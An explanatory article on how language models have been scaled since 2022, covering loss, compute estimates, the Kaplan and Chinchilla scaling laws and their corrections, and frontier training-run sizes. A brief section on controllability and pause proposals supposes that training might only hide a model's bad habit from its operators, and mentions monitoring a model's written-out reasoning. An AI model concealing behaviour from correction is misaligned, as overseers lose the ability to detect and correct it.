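# Scaling language models since 2022, and whether their growing abilities justify slowing down

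## What does it mean to scale a language model?

A language model is a computer program that estimates how likely each possible next word is, given the start of a passage. It can write by choosing a likely word, adding it to the passage and estimating again. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. Scaling a language model means training a larger one, on more text and with more computation, while keeping the basic method much the same. Developers were already scaling models before 2020, but since 2022 the amounts of text and computation have grown greatly, and so have the models' abilities.

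That history raises the factual questions of how reliably scaling improves a model, which abilities it brings, and how much of the recent progress comes instead from better methods. It also raises the practical question of whether developers should hold off on further scaling until people know how to control the resulting models. People who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether to hold off.

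### Tokens, parameters and loss

Before a model can process text, software splits the text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) describes a model called Gopher with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. At each position in a text, Gopher gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

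The model calculates these probabilities mostly by multiplying by large tables of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The number of parameters, N, is the model's size. Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that passes the text through a stack of similar layers. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) shows that, for the usual design, N is about 12 times the number of layers times the square of their width. OpenAI's GPT-3, introduced in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), has 96 layers of width 12,288. The formula gives 174 billion parameters, close to the 175 billion usually quoted.

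The parameters start out more or less random, and pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, gives them useful values. The training program runs the model on many passages of text, checks what probability the model assigned to each token that came next, and adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have raised that probability. D is the number of tokens the model processes during pretraining.

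Pretraining improves a score called the loss, also known as cross-entropy or log-perplexity. Lower is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose the model is given "I really like" and assigns "chocolate" a probability of 0.25. That word then contributes the negative natural logarithm of 0.25, which is 1.39. A probability of 0.9 would contribute 0.11, and complete certainty would contribute zero. If the model gave "really" a probability of 0.1 and "like" 0.5, those words contribute 2.30 and 0.69. The loss is the average over the three words, 1.46. The loss that matters is measured on text the model did not see in training, where memorizing doesn't help.

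Perplexity undoes the logarithm in the loss by raising e to the power of the loss. A loss of 1.46 is a perplexity of 4.3, meaning that the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among 4.3 equally likely tokens. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), put the loss of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, at about 0.99, which is a perplexity of about 2.7. The loss figure also appears in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Pachocki describes pretraining as training a compressor, because a program that predicts text well can also store it in fewer bits. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to roughly 1.4 bits per token.

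These figures are easy to misuse. Cotra and Denain (2026) explain in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the 0.99 comes from a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, whereas Brown and colleagues reported GPT-3's perplexity of 20.5 on the Penn Tree Bank, an old test collection of English text. Because the texts differ, the gap between 2.7 and 20.5 does not measure progress. Perplexity per token also depends on how software cuts up the text. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, the LessWrong commentator Davidmanheim (2026) pointed out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. The loss cannot reach zero on ordinary text, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, nobody can be sure that "chocolate" will follow "I really like".

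### What happens after pretraining

A model that has only been pretrained is awkward to use. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026), a set of university lecture notes, gives the example of a model that is given a question and continues with more questions of the same sort, which is a reasonable prediction of text but useless as an answer. Developers therefore train the model further, which is called post-training. One part of post-training is more next-token prediction, now on examples of instructions with good responses. Another part is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, people or a program score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. For mathematics and programming, a program can do the scoring by checking whether the answer is right or the code passes its tests.

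Raschka says that pretraining gives a model knowledge and post-training lets it access that knowledge. Hanada describes an experiment that fits this view, in which researchers fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 carefully chosen prompt-response pairs and found this was enough to bring out good answers. The experiment is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning on hard reasoning problems, which Raschka says has received most of the attention lately.

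### Counting the computation

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training, in units of FLOP (floating-point operations). For pretraining there is a simple estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The six has a plain explanation, which Brown and colleagues set out in an appendix. To make a prediction, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much work again, which makes four more. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and went through 300 billion tokens, so

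6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ operations.

Brown and colleagues list 3.14 × 10²³ operations in their table because they start from the unrounded 174.6 billion parameters. A machine performing a million billion operations per second would need about ten years to do that many.

The estimate is rough. It leaves out the computation for attention, the part of a transformer that relates tokens to one another, which Brown and colleagues put at typically under 10% of the total. For Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the rule gives 5.04 × 10²³, while *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) gives 5.76 × 10²³, about 14% more. The rule also assumes a dense model, one that uses all of its parameters on every token. Some newer models, called mixtures of experts, use only a fraction of their parameters on each token,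 so N must count only the parameters in use. The rule doesn't cover reinforcement learning or the computation used to run the finished model.

### The power law

Kaplan and colleagues wanted to know how the loss depends on N, D and C. They trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on anything from 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. The shape of the network turned out to matter little: a deep, narrow model and a shallow, wide one with the same number of parameters reached nearly the same loss. Size mattered a great deal, and in a very regular way. As long as data was plentiful and training long enough, the loss followed

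L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where N_c is a constant that depends on the vocabulary and the way the text is cut up. The same form fitted the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.095, and the amount of compute, with an exponent of 0.050 if one spends the compute in the best way. Researchers call such fitted formulas scaling laws.

Each of these formulas is a power law, which means that multiplying the input by a given factor always multiplies the output by a corresponding factor, whatever the starting point. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95, and using ten times the compute multiplies it by 0.89. Returns diminish because the exponents are small. For a model with a loss of 3.0, the formula predicts a loss of 2.67 with ten times the compute and 2.38 with a hundred times. The second tenfold increase lowers the loss slightly less than the first (0.29 against 0.33) and takes ten times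 as much additional compute, so each added unit of compute lowers the loss by about one eleventh as much. Hanada calculates that halving the loss by adding parameters alone takes about 10,000 times as many. Halving it by adding compute takes about a million times as much, using Kaplan and colleagues' exponent.

Developers kept paying for scale despite those seemingly poor returns largely because the results were predictable. A developer can train a series of small, cheap models, fit a curve to their losses, and estimate the loss of a model too expensive to train as a trial. GPT-3 was a test of this, and Brown and colleagues found that the trend continued over another factor of 100 in compute with only slight deviations. Nothing guarantees that the trend will continue, and Kaplan and colleagues themselves wrote that it must flatten eventually.

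The loss is also a logarithm, so small changes in it are larger than they look. If the loss per token falls by 0.01, the probability the model gives to a whole passage of 1,000 tokens rises by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Diminishing returns in loss therefore need not mean diminishing returns in what a model can do. The formula contains only N, D, C and L, none of which measures ability. Brown and colleagues found that lower loss went with better results across a broad range of language tasks, but they observed this only for the tasks they tried.

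### The field at the start of 2022

Under the rule C ≈ 6ND, the same compute can train a large model on little text or a small one on a lot. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers should use most of any increase in compute to make models larger. In their experiments, larger models learned more from each token, and the best use of a fixed amount of compute was to train a very large model and stop well before it had finished improving. In their fit, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the amount of data as only C^0.27. With ten times the compute, the best model would be about five times larger and train on about twice as much text.

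GPT-3 and its smaller versions followed this advice. Brown and colleagues compared the 2.7-billion-parameter version with RoBERTa-Large, an earlier model with 355 million parameters. Both took about the same compute to train, but RoBERTa-Large processed 2 trillion tokens and the GPT-3 version processed 300 billion.

According to Brown and colleagues, the largest transformer language models had already grown from 100 million parameters to 17 billion in the years just before GPT-3, which was ten times larger again. Gopher followed in December 2021. In January 2022, Microsoft and Nvidia described Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion parameters, in *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022), and called it the largest model of its kind. The sizes and token counts below are from Hoffmann and colleagues, and the other two columns are calculated from them.

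| Model | Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (billions) | Tokens per parameter | 6ND (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 137 | 168 | 1.2 | 1.4 × 10²³ |
| GPT-3 | 175 | 300 | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Jurassic-1 | 178 | 300 | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Gopher | 280 | 300 | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 | 270 | 0.5 | 8.6 × 10²³ |

Developers had gone further than the advice. Megatron-Turing NLG took about 2.7 times the compute of GPT-3. By Kaplan and colleagues' exponent, it should have been trained on roughly 30% more data, but it was trained on 10% less. Rae and colleagues had collected some 2.3 trillion tokens for Gopher and used about an eighth of them, so a shortage of text does not explain the choice, at least in Gopher's case. Within months, Hoffmann and colleagues used a smaller model called Chinchilla to argue that the whole field had the balance between model size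 and data wrong.

Gopher is a good indicator of what such models could do. Rae and colleagues tested it on 152 tasks, and it beat the best previous language model on about 81% of those with a comparable earlier result. Scale had helped most with reading comprehension and fact-checking, and less with logic and mathematics.

### Control, pauses and pacing

Controllability is the degree to which people can predict, monitor, correct and stop what a model does. An operator may have some of these abilities without the others. For example, they may be able to shut a model down but not notice when they should, or they may notice a bad habit but find that further training only hides it. Loss measures how well a model predicts text, not how controllable it is, so a developer can know a model's loss precisely and still have little idea how the model will behave when it is running on its own.

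People who worry about this gap have proposed pauses and pacing. A pause halts the training of models beyond some level, for a set time or until some condition holds. Pacing means deliberately slowing the arrival of more capable models, without necessarily stopping it.

A single proposal can turn out to be either a pause or a way of pacing development. Pachocki, in a passage that Davidmanheim quotes, wants developers to commit to common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross the first limit until people could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough to meet a concrete milestone, and further limits would follow. One such milestone could be a successor to today's practice of monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer. If researchers reach the milestone before any developer reaches the limit, nobody has to stop and the scheme only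 paces development. If the research takes longer, developers have to pause at the limit, with no end date.

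## How should a training budget be split between model size and data?

A developer usually knows before training how much compute it can use, because it knows how many chips it has and for how long, but it still has to choose the model's size. In March 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind looked for the compute-optimal split, the one that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They concluded that size and data should grow at the same rate, so a model with twice the parameters should get twice the tokens. Kaplan and colleagues had advised putting most of any extra compute into size.

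### Three estimates of the best split

One estimate came from training curves. The team trained models ranging from 70 million to over 10 billion parameters, each at four lengths, the longest 16 times the shortest. At each of 1,500 levels of compute C, they found the run with the lowest loss and noted its model size and token count. Power laws fitted to these points gave a best model size and a best amount of data that both grow as C^0.50.

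For another estimate, they fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ operations, and trained models of many sizes at each, giving smaller models more tokens to keep the total compute the same. At each budget, plotting final loss against model size gave a U-shaped curve, because loss was higher for models too small to make use of the text and for models trained on too little text for their size. They fitted a parabola to each curve and took its lowest point, which gave exponents of 0.49 for size and 0.51 for data. Repeating this on a collection of web pages and on computer code gave exponents for size of 0.50 and 0.53, respectively.

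Finally, they fitted a single formula to all the final losses, and it gave 0.46 and 0.54. All of these results are far from Kaplan and colleagues' 0.73 and 0.27.

In practice, the finding became a rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter. By the training-curve estimate, a model with 1 billion parameters needs 20 billion tokens, and a model with 1 trillion parameters needs 21 trillion tokens. A model the size of GPT-3 needs about 4 trillion tokens, but GPT-3 was trained on only 300 billion.

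### The formula and its optimum

The fitted formula is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. A/N^α is the extra loss from limited size, which would remain however long the training. B/D^β is the extra loss from stopping after D tokens.

With compute fixed, D equals C/(6N), so a larger model shrinks the size term and enlarges the data term. The loss is lowest where the two effects cancel. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives

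αA/N^α = βB/D^β

This means that, at the optimum, 1% more parameters would lower the loss by as much as 1% more data. Substituting C/(6N) for D and solving gives

N_opt = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D_opt = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). Because α and β are similar, both exponents come out near one half, which is why size and data should grow nearly in step.

Gopher has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives it a size term of 0.052 and a data term of 0.251, for a predicted loss of 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.99. Most of its avoidable loss therefore came from too little data. By these constants, even an infinitely large model trained on the same 300 billion tokens would only reach 1.94. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens takes similar compute (5.9 × 10²³ operations by the 6ND rule, against Gopher's 5.0 × 10²³).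 Its size term is 0.083 and its data term is 0.163, so its predicted loss is also 1.94.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

The three estimates of the best model size for Gopher's budget ranged from 40 to 70 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues used that budget to train Chinchilla, at the upper end of the range, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. This was a demanding test of the prediction because the budget was almost 200 times the largest in their equal-compute experiments.

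| Test | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| Natural Questions (facts from memory, five examples given) | 24.5% | 31.5% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 79.2% | 80.8% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 81.8% | 81.8% |

Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on only four of the 57 MMLU subjects and four of the 62 BIG-bench tasks. Its MMLU score beat the 63.4% that forecasters had expected the best model to reach more than a year later, in June 2023. It was also much cheaper to run because it was a quarter of Gopher's size.

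The comparison between Chinchilla and Gopher is imperfect. Chinchilla was trained on over four times as much text, so its training data was more likely to include test passages, and the team gave less weight to text-prediction scores for that reason. It also used a newer optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and a slightly different way of cutting text into tokens. These were the only two comparable runs at that scale. Still, such details can't easily explain why Chinchilla, a much smaller model, scored 7 to 11 points higher on broad tests. Its lower loss did not make its unprompted text less toxic. Automatic toxicity scores were almost the same for the two models, averaging 0.087 for Chinchilla and 0.081 for Gopher.

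### Why Kaplan and colleagues got a different answer

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the gap between their results and those of Kaplan and colleagues came from the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it over the course of a run, and the loss is lowest when this decrease ends as training ends. Kaplan and colleagues used the same long schedule for all their runs, so a loss measured partway through was higher than a short run with a matching schedule would have reached. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar explanation, but two papers from 2024 found that the schedule explains little of the gap.

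*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) traces most of the difference between the two laws to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. They left out the embedding parameters, which form a table that turns each token into a list of numbers. The table is a negligible share of a large model, but it makes up half of a model with about 10 million other parameters. As small models grow, the table grows more slowly than the rest, so a count that leaves it out rises by a larger percentage than the true size. This made the best model size seem to grow faster with the training budget than it does.

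To check this, Pearce and Song assumed that the Chinchilla formula was correct, simulated 20 models across Kaplan and colleagues' range of sizes, and left embeddings out of the parameter counts. The exponent for size was 0.74 to 0.78, depending on the constants, close to the original 0.73. They also trained five tiny models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

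In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) went from one answer to the other by changing one thing at a time. They first imitated Kaplan and colleagues' set-up with models of 5 to 901 million parameters, and got an exponent of 0.84 on one dataset. Kaplan and colleagues' figure was 0.88 before a correction and 0.73 after it. When Porian and colleagues counted the compute of the last layer, which gives each token in the vocabulary a probability, their exponent fell to 0.71.

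Shortening the warmup, the opening period when the learning rate climbs from near zero, lowered the exponent to 0.60. The original warmup lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, longer than the best total training length for some of the small models. Those models had to train on extra text to finish it, which made small models seem to need more data than they do. Matching the learning-rate schedule to each run, the change that Hoffmann and colleagues had thought essential, lowered the exponent only to 0.57. Tuning the learning rate and the batch size (the amount of text per training step) separately for each model size brought it to 0.50, even without lowering the learning rate during training.

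The papers disagree on how much each cause contributed. Correcting the counting alone closes nearly the whole gap in Pearce and Song's simulation, but less than half of it in the experiments by Porian and colleagues. Both papers attribute the error to the small models, where choices that hardly matter at large scale distorted the trend. This distortion produces large errors when a developer extends the trend to a model thousands of times larger.

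### The error in the fitted formula

Chinchilla's own analysis also contained a mistake. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, a replication by the research organization Epoch AI, recovered the results of about 240 training runs from the positions and colors of dots in a published chart. Fitting the same formula to them gave different constants:

L(N, D) = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

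Hoffmann and colleagues reported a suspiciously narrow range for the size exponent, 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that a range this narrow would take about 600,000 training runs, but Hoffmann's team had done a few hundred. One of the original authors later confirmed that the problem arose because the team had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, and on that scale the search for the best constants stopped too early. The paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

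The mistake affected only the formula, and correcting it strengthened the rule. The original constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, which disagrees with the other two estimates and with the ratio used for Chinchilla itself. The corrected constants imply about 20. For Chinchilla's compute, they give an optimum of roughly 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, close to the model DeepMind trained.

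The new constants also shrink Chinchilla's predicted advantage. Gopher's predicted loss becomes 2.00 and Chinchilla's 1.97, half the earlier gap, and an infinitely large model trained on Gopher's data would now do slightly better than Chinchilla, at 1.95. Even the new constants are imprecise, with a standard error of 1,293 on the estimate of 2,085. The ratio is much better established than the separate terms.

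Later checks support the same conclusion. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, noticed that the published sizes of DeepMind's models differ by up to 15% from those given by a standard formula. They refitted the law under three interpretations of the sizes, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter each time. Deliberately distorting the sizes mattered only when it changed small and large models by different proportions, for instance by adding a fixed number of parameters to each, which is much like the mistake of leaving out embeddings. The survey *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) is less reassuring about scaling laws in general, because every fitting choice that it examined changed the resulting law.

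### Why developers train small models for longer

The rule of 20 minimizes the cost of training and ignores the cost of using the model afterwards. Running a finished model takes about 2N operations per token. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, therefore look for the size and training length that reach a given loss with the smallest total of

6 × N × D_training + 2 × N × D_use

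where D_use is the number of tokens the model will read and write over its lifetime. The more people use the model, the more it pays to make it small and train it for longer.

The equal-compute curves are nearly flat around their lowest points, so a developer can make a model considerably smaller than the optimal size with little extra training compute. Under the refitted constants, a model half the optimal size for Chinchilla's compute can match the optimal model's loss if it trains on about 3.4 trillion tokens. This takes 26% more training compute but halves the compute needed for each token of use, so the savings make up for the extra training after about 2 trillion tokens of use. The training compute needed rises quickly at smaller sizes, and a model a quarter of the optimal size would need over four times as much as the optimal model.

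Sardana and colleagues give similar examples. A developer who wants the quality of a compute-optimal 13-billion-parameter model and expects 2 trillion tokens of use can save 17% of total compute by training a 7-billion-parameter model for longer. If the developer instead wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and expects 10 trillion tokens of use, the best choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times the data, which saves 28%. These calculations use the original Chinchilla constants, and the corrected ones would change the exact savings.

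Sardana and colleagues trained 47 small models, with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, on between 10 and 10,000 tokens per parameter and found no point at which the loss stopped falling. Only the smallest model went to 10,000, and the others stopped at 1,000 or below. The extra tokens helped less than predicted by a formula fitted only to runs with ordinary ratios of tokens to parameters.

Meta had already adopted this approach. *LLaMA* (2023), the paper on its first family of openly released models, notes that Chinchilla's rule recommends 200 billion tokens for a 10-billion-parameter model, but Meta's 7-billion-parameter model was still improving after a trillion. The 13-billion version beat GPT-3 on most tests, though it was less than a tenth of the size. The table follows the family over time. The figures for the smallest models come from *Agentic Large Language Models*, those for the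 65-billion model from *From Words to Watts* (2023), and those for the 405-billion model from Meta's own report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 | 1.4 | 20 |
| LLaMA 7B | 7 | 1.0 | 143 |
| LLaMA 65B | 65 | 1.4 | 22 |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 | 2.0 | 286 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 | 15 | 1,875 |
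| Llama 3 405B | 405 | 15.6 | 39 |

Meta trained its small models far past the optimum and kept its largest ones close to it. For the 405-billion-parameter model, it ran its own equal-compute experiments with budgets up to 10²² operations, then extended the trend to the 3.8 × 10²⁵ it planned to spend. It predicted an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, or about 41 tokens per parameter, twice Chinchilla's ratio of 20. The best ratio depends on the data and the training method, and may change with scale.

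### How the rule stands in 2026

Researchers disagree about whether the best ratio of data to model size rises or falls as compute grows. In Meta's experiments, the best amount of data grew as C^0.53, so the ratio rises slowly. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) argues that fitting parabolas to equal-compute curves, a method Meta also used, gives systematically biased results. Its refit of 217 of DeepMind's smaller runs has the best model size growing as C^0.57 and data as C^0.43, so the ratio would fall by a factor of about 2.5 for every thousandfold increase in compute. Over the budgets used so far, either change is small compared with the gap between Gopher's ratio of 1 and Chinchilla's 20.

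Other recent work concerns predictions away from the optimum, which matter more now that developers train small models for so long. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) tested laws fitted only to runs with a single ratio of tokens to parameters. At other ratios, Chinchilla's formula explained 78% of the variation in loss on average, and Kaplan and colleagues' formula explained 50%. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula in which the effects of size and data interact instead of simply adding up. On one large set of runs, its error for models larger than those in the fit was about a third of Chinchilla's, though it was hardly better for the most distant predictions.

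Chinchilla's formula also assumes that fresh text is free and that the model reads it only once. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) adds a term for overfitting, in which a model too large for its data memorizes the text instead of learning from it. When data is free, the new law gives the same optimum as Chinchilla's. As data gets more expensive, the law favors using less text and training on it more times.

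A harder problem for the rule is that many current models are mixtures of experts. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) explains that in such a model, many small sub-networks replace part of each layer, and a routing function sends each token to only a few of them. DeepMind fitted its law to dense models, so it is unclear whether the rule should count all the parameters or only those active on each token.

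The choice makes a big difference for the openly released models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The figures come from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Tokens per total parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash | 284 | 13 | 32 | 113 | 2,462 |
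| V4-Pro | 1,600 | 49 | 33 | 21 | 673 |
| V4.1-Flash | 552 | 16 | 45 | 82 | 2,813 |

V4-Pro's ratio of training tokens to parameters almost exactly matches Chinchilla's rule if we count all its parameters, but is more than 30 times higher if we count only the active ones. Training compute and most of the cost of use depend on the active parameters, so the active count is the natural one for budgeting. But parameters that are inactive for one token are active for others, and a model with more of them can store more. The equivalent number of dense parameters probably lies between the two counts. Hoffmann and colleagues mention earlier work in which the benefit of extra experts shrank as models grew, but they caution that this work held the number of training tokens fixed and so may have underestimated the benefit.

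DeepSeek's newest model continues the move toward smaller models and more data. V4.1-Flash has a third of V4-Pro's total parameters and about a third of its active ones, with even fewer active while it reads a prompt. It trained on 45 trillion tokens of text and images, compared with V4-Pro's 33 trillion. By the 6ND rule, its training took less than half as much compute. DeepSeek reports that the two models still had comparable knowledge, reasoning and coding ability before post-training, and attributes this partly to better training data.

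## How large have training runs become, and what could stop their growth?

Most of what outsiders know about the largest training runs comes from estimates, chiefly those of Epoch AI, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reveal little about how large their models are or how much text they trained on. OpenAI last published these figures for a flagship model in 2020, with GPT-3, while DeepSeek publishes them for its models. Epoch AI keeps a database of models going back to 1950. According to Our World in Data, a statistics website that charts the database, 1,102 of the models count as notable, and about half of those have no figure for training compute, including many of the newest leading models.

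### How outsiders estimate a training run

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the database, explains that papers often don't report compute, model size or dataset size in a usable form. If the developer gives parameters and tokens, the 6ND rule is enough to estimate compute. For a DeepSeek model from May 2024, Epoch AI multiplied 21 billion active parameters by 8.1 trillion tokens and by six to get 1.02 × 10²⁴ operations. Its estimate for GLM-4, another Chinese model, is much less certain. The developer mentioned ten trillion tokens but no model size, so Epoch AI guessed 200 billion parameters, which gives 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

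A training run's size can also be estimated from the hardware it used. Leaked data cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can perform at most 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so the chips could have done no more than about 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations in 95 days. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took around 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which would mean the chips ran at about a third of their top speed. That is normal for a large run.

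If no information about a training run's size leaks, the model's benchmark scores give a hint. To find models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, Epoch AI looked for any that scored at least as well as the weakest models known to exceed that amount. This works less well as training methods improve, because a smaller run can then reach the same score.

The range for GPT-4.5 in the table below is a rough estimate based on cost. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the cost of Grok 4 at around $500 million and that of GPT-4.5 somewhat lower, but also uses $200 million as an illustrative cost for GPT-4.5's pretraining. At Grok 4's cost per operation, $200 million to $500 million would pay for 2 × 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

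*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, reports Anthropic's disclosure that most of its frontier Claude models used no more than 10²⁶ operations, including post-training, and that many used considerably less. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the statement covers most of the year's releases but does not rule out that the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, used more.

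In the table, "est." marks an outside estimate, and "calc." a figure calculated by applying the 6ND rule to the developer's own numbers. Unmarked figures are the developers' own, and a dash means the developer disclosed no figure. *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (Schmidt, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) also gives PaLM's size. Google, Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot published the remaining figures for PaLM, Llama 2, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 with the models.

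| Model | Year | Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 2022 | 540 | 0.78 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ calc. |
| LLaMA 65B | 2023 | 65 | 1.4 | 5.5 × 10²³ calc. |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | – | – | 2 × 10²⁵ est. |
| Llama 2 70B | 2023 | 70 | 2.0 | 8.4 × 10²³ calc. |
| Llama 3 405B | 2024 | 405 | 15.6 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671 (37 active) | 14.8 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ calc. |
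| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | – | – | 2–5 × 10²⁶ est. |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | – | – | 5 × 10²⁶ est. |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1,000 (32 active) | 15.5 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ calc. |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | – | – | below GPT-4.5, est. |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1,600 (49 active) | 33 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ calc. |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | 2026 | – | – | at most 10²⁶ |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | – | – | 9.4 × 10²⁶ est. |

Parameter count has become a poor guide to training compute. Kimi K2 has almost twice as many parameters as PaLM and was trained on twenty times as much text, but it took only about 20% more compute because it uses only 32 billion of its parameters on each token. The compute gap between open and closed models is wide. By these figures, GPT-6 Astra took nearly 100 times the compute of DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

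### How fast the runs are growing

According to the November 2026 version of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. Better chips account for the difference, as a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023.

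Training data has grown more slowly than compute. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens in 2020, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash trained on 45 trillion (some of them from images) in 2026. This is a 150-fold rise, or a little over twofold a year. Chinchilla's rule implies roughly the same rate, since the best amount of data grows as the square root of compute, so a fivefold yearly rise in compute calls for a 2.2-fold rise in data.

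The newest training runs fall short of the trend of fivefold growth a year. GPT-6 Astra came out three and a half years after GPT-4 and used about 47 times the compute, which is growth of about threefold a year, compared with 4.4-fold a year between GPT-3 and GPT-4. The record has less than doubled recently, from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025 to Astra's 9.4 × 10²⁶ in September 2026. This evidence is only suggestive, because many leading models are missing from the database and a larger run could have escaped notice.

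Training runs that were recently considered extreme are becoming common. Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and Epoch AI expected about 30 such models by early 2027. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that several of the best models will not be among them.

### Why GPT-5 was a smaller run, and GPT-6 was not

OpenAI had historically used about 100 times more training compute for each whole-numbered GPT than for the one before. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* forecast that training GPT-5 would take 10²⁷ operations and cost around $2 billion. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and Epoch AI concluded that it had very likely taken less compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier.

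Until about September 2024, developers typically spent 100 times more compute on pretraining than on post-training. Then new reinforcement learning methods made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. Because post-training used only about 1% of the compute, tripling it added little to the total. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new methods let a developer get the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its illustration, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could instead spend $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training.

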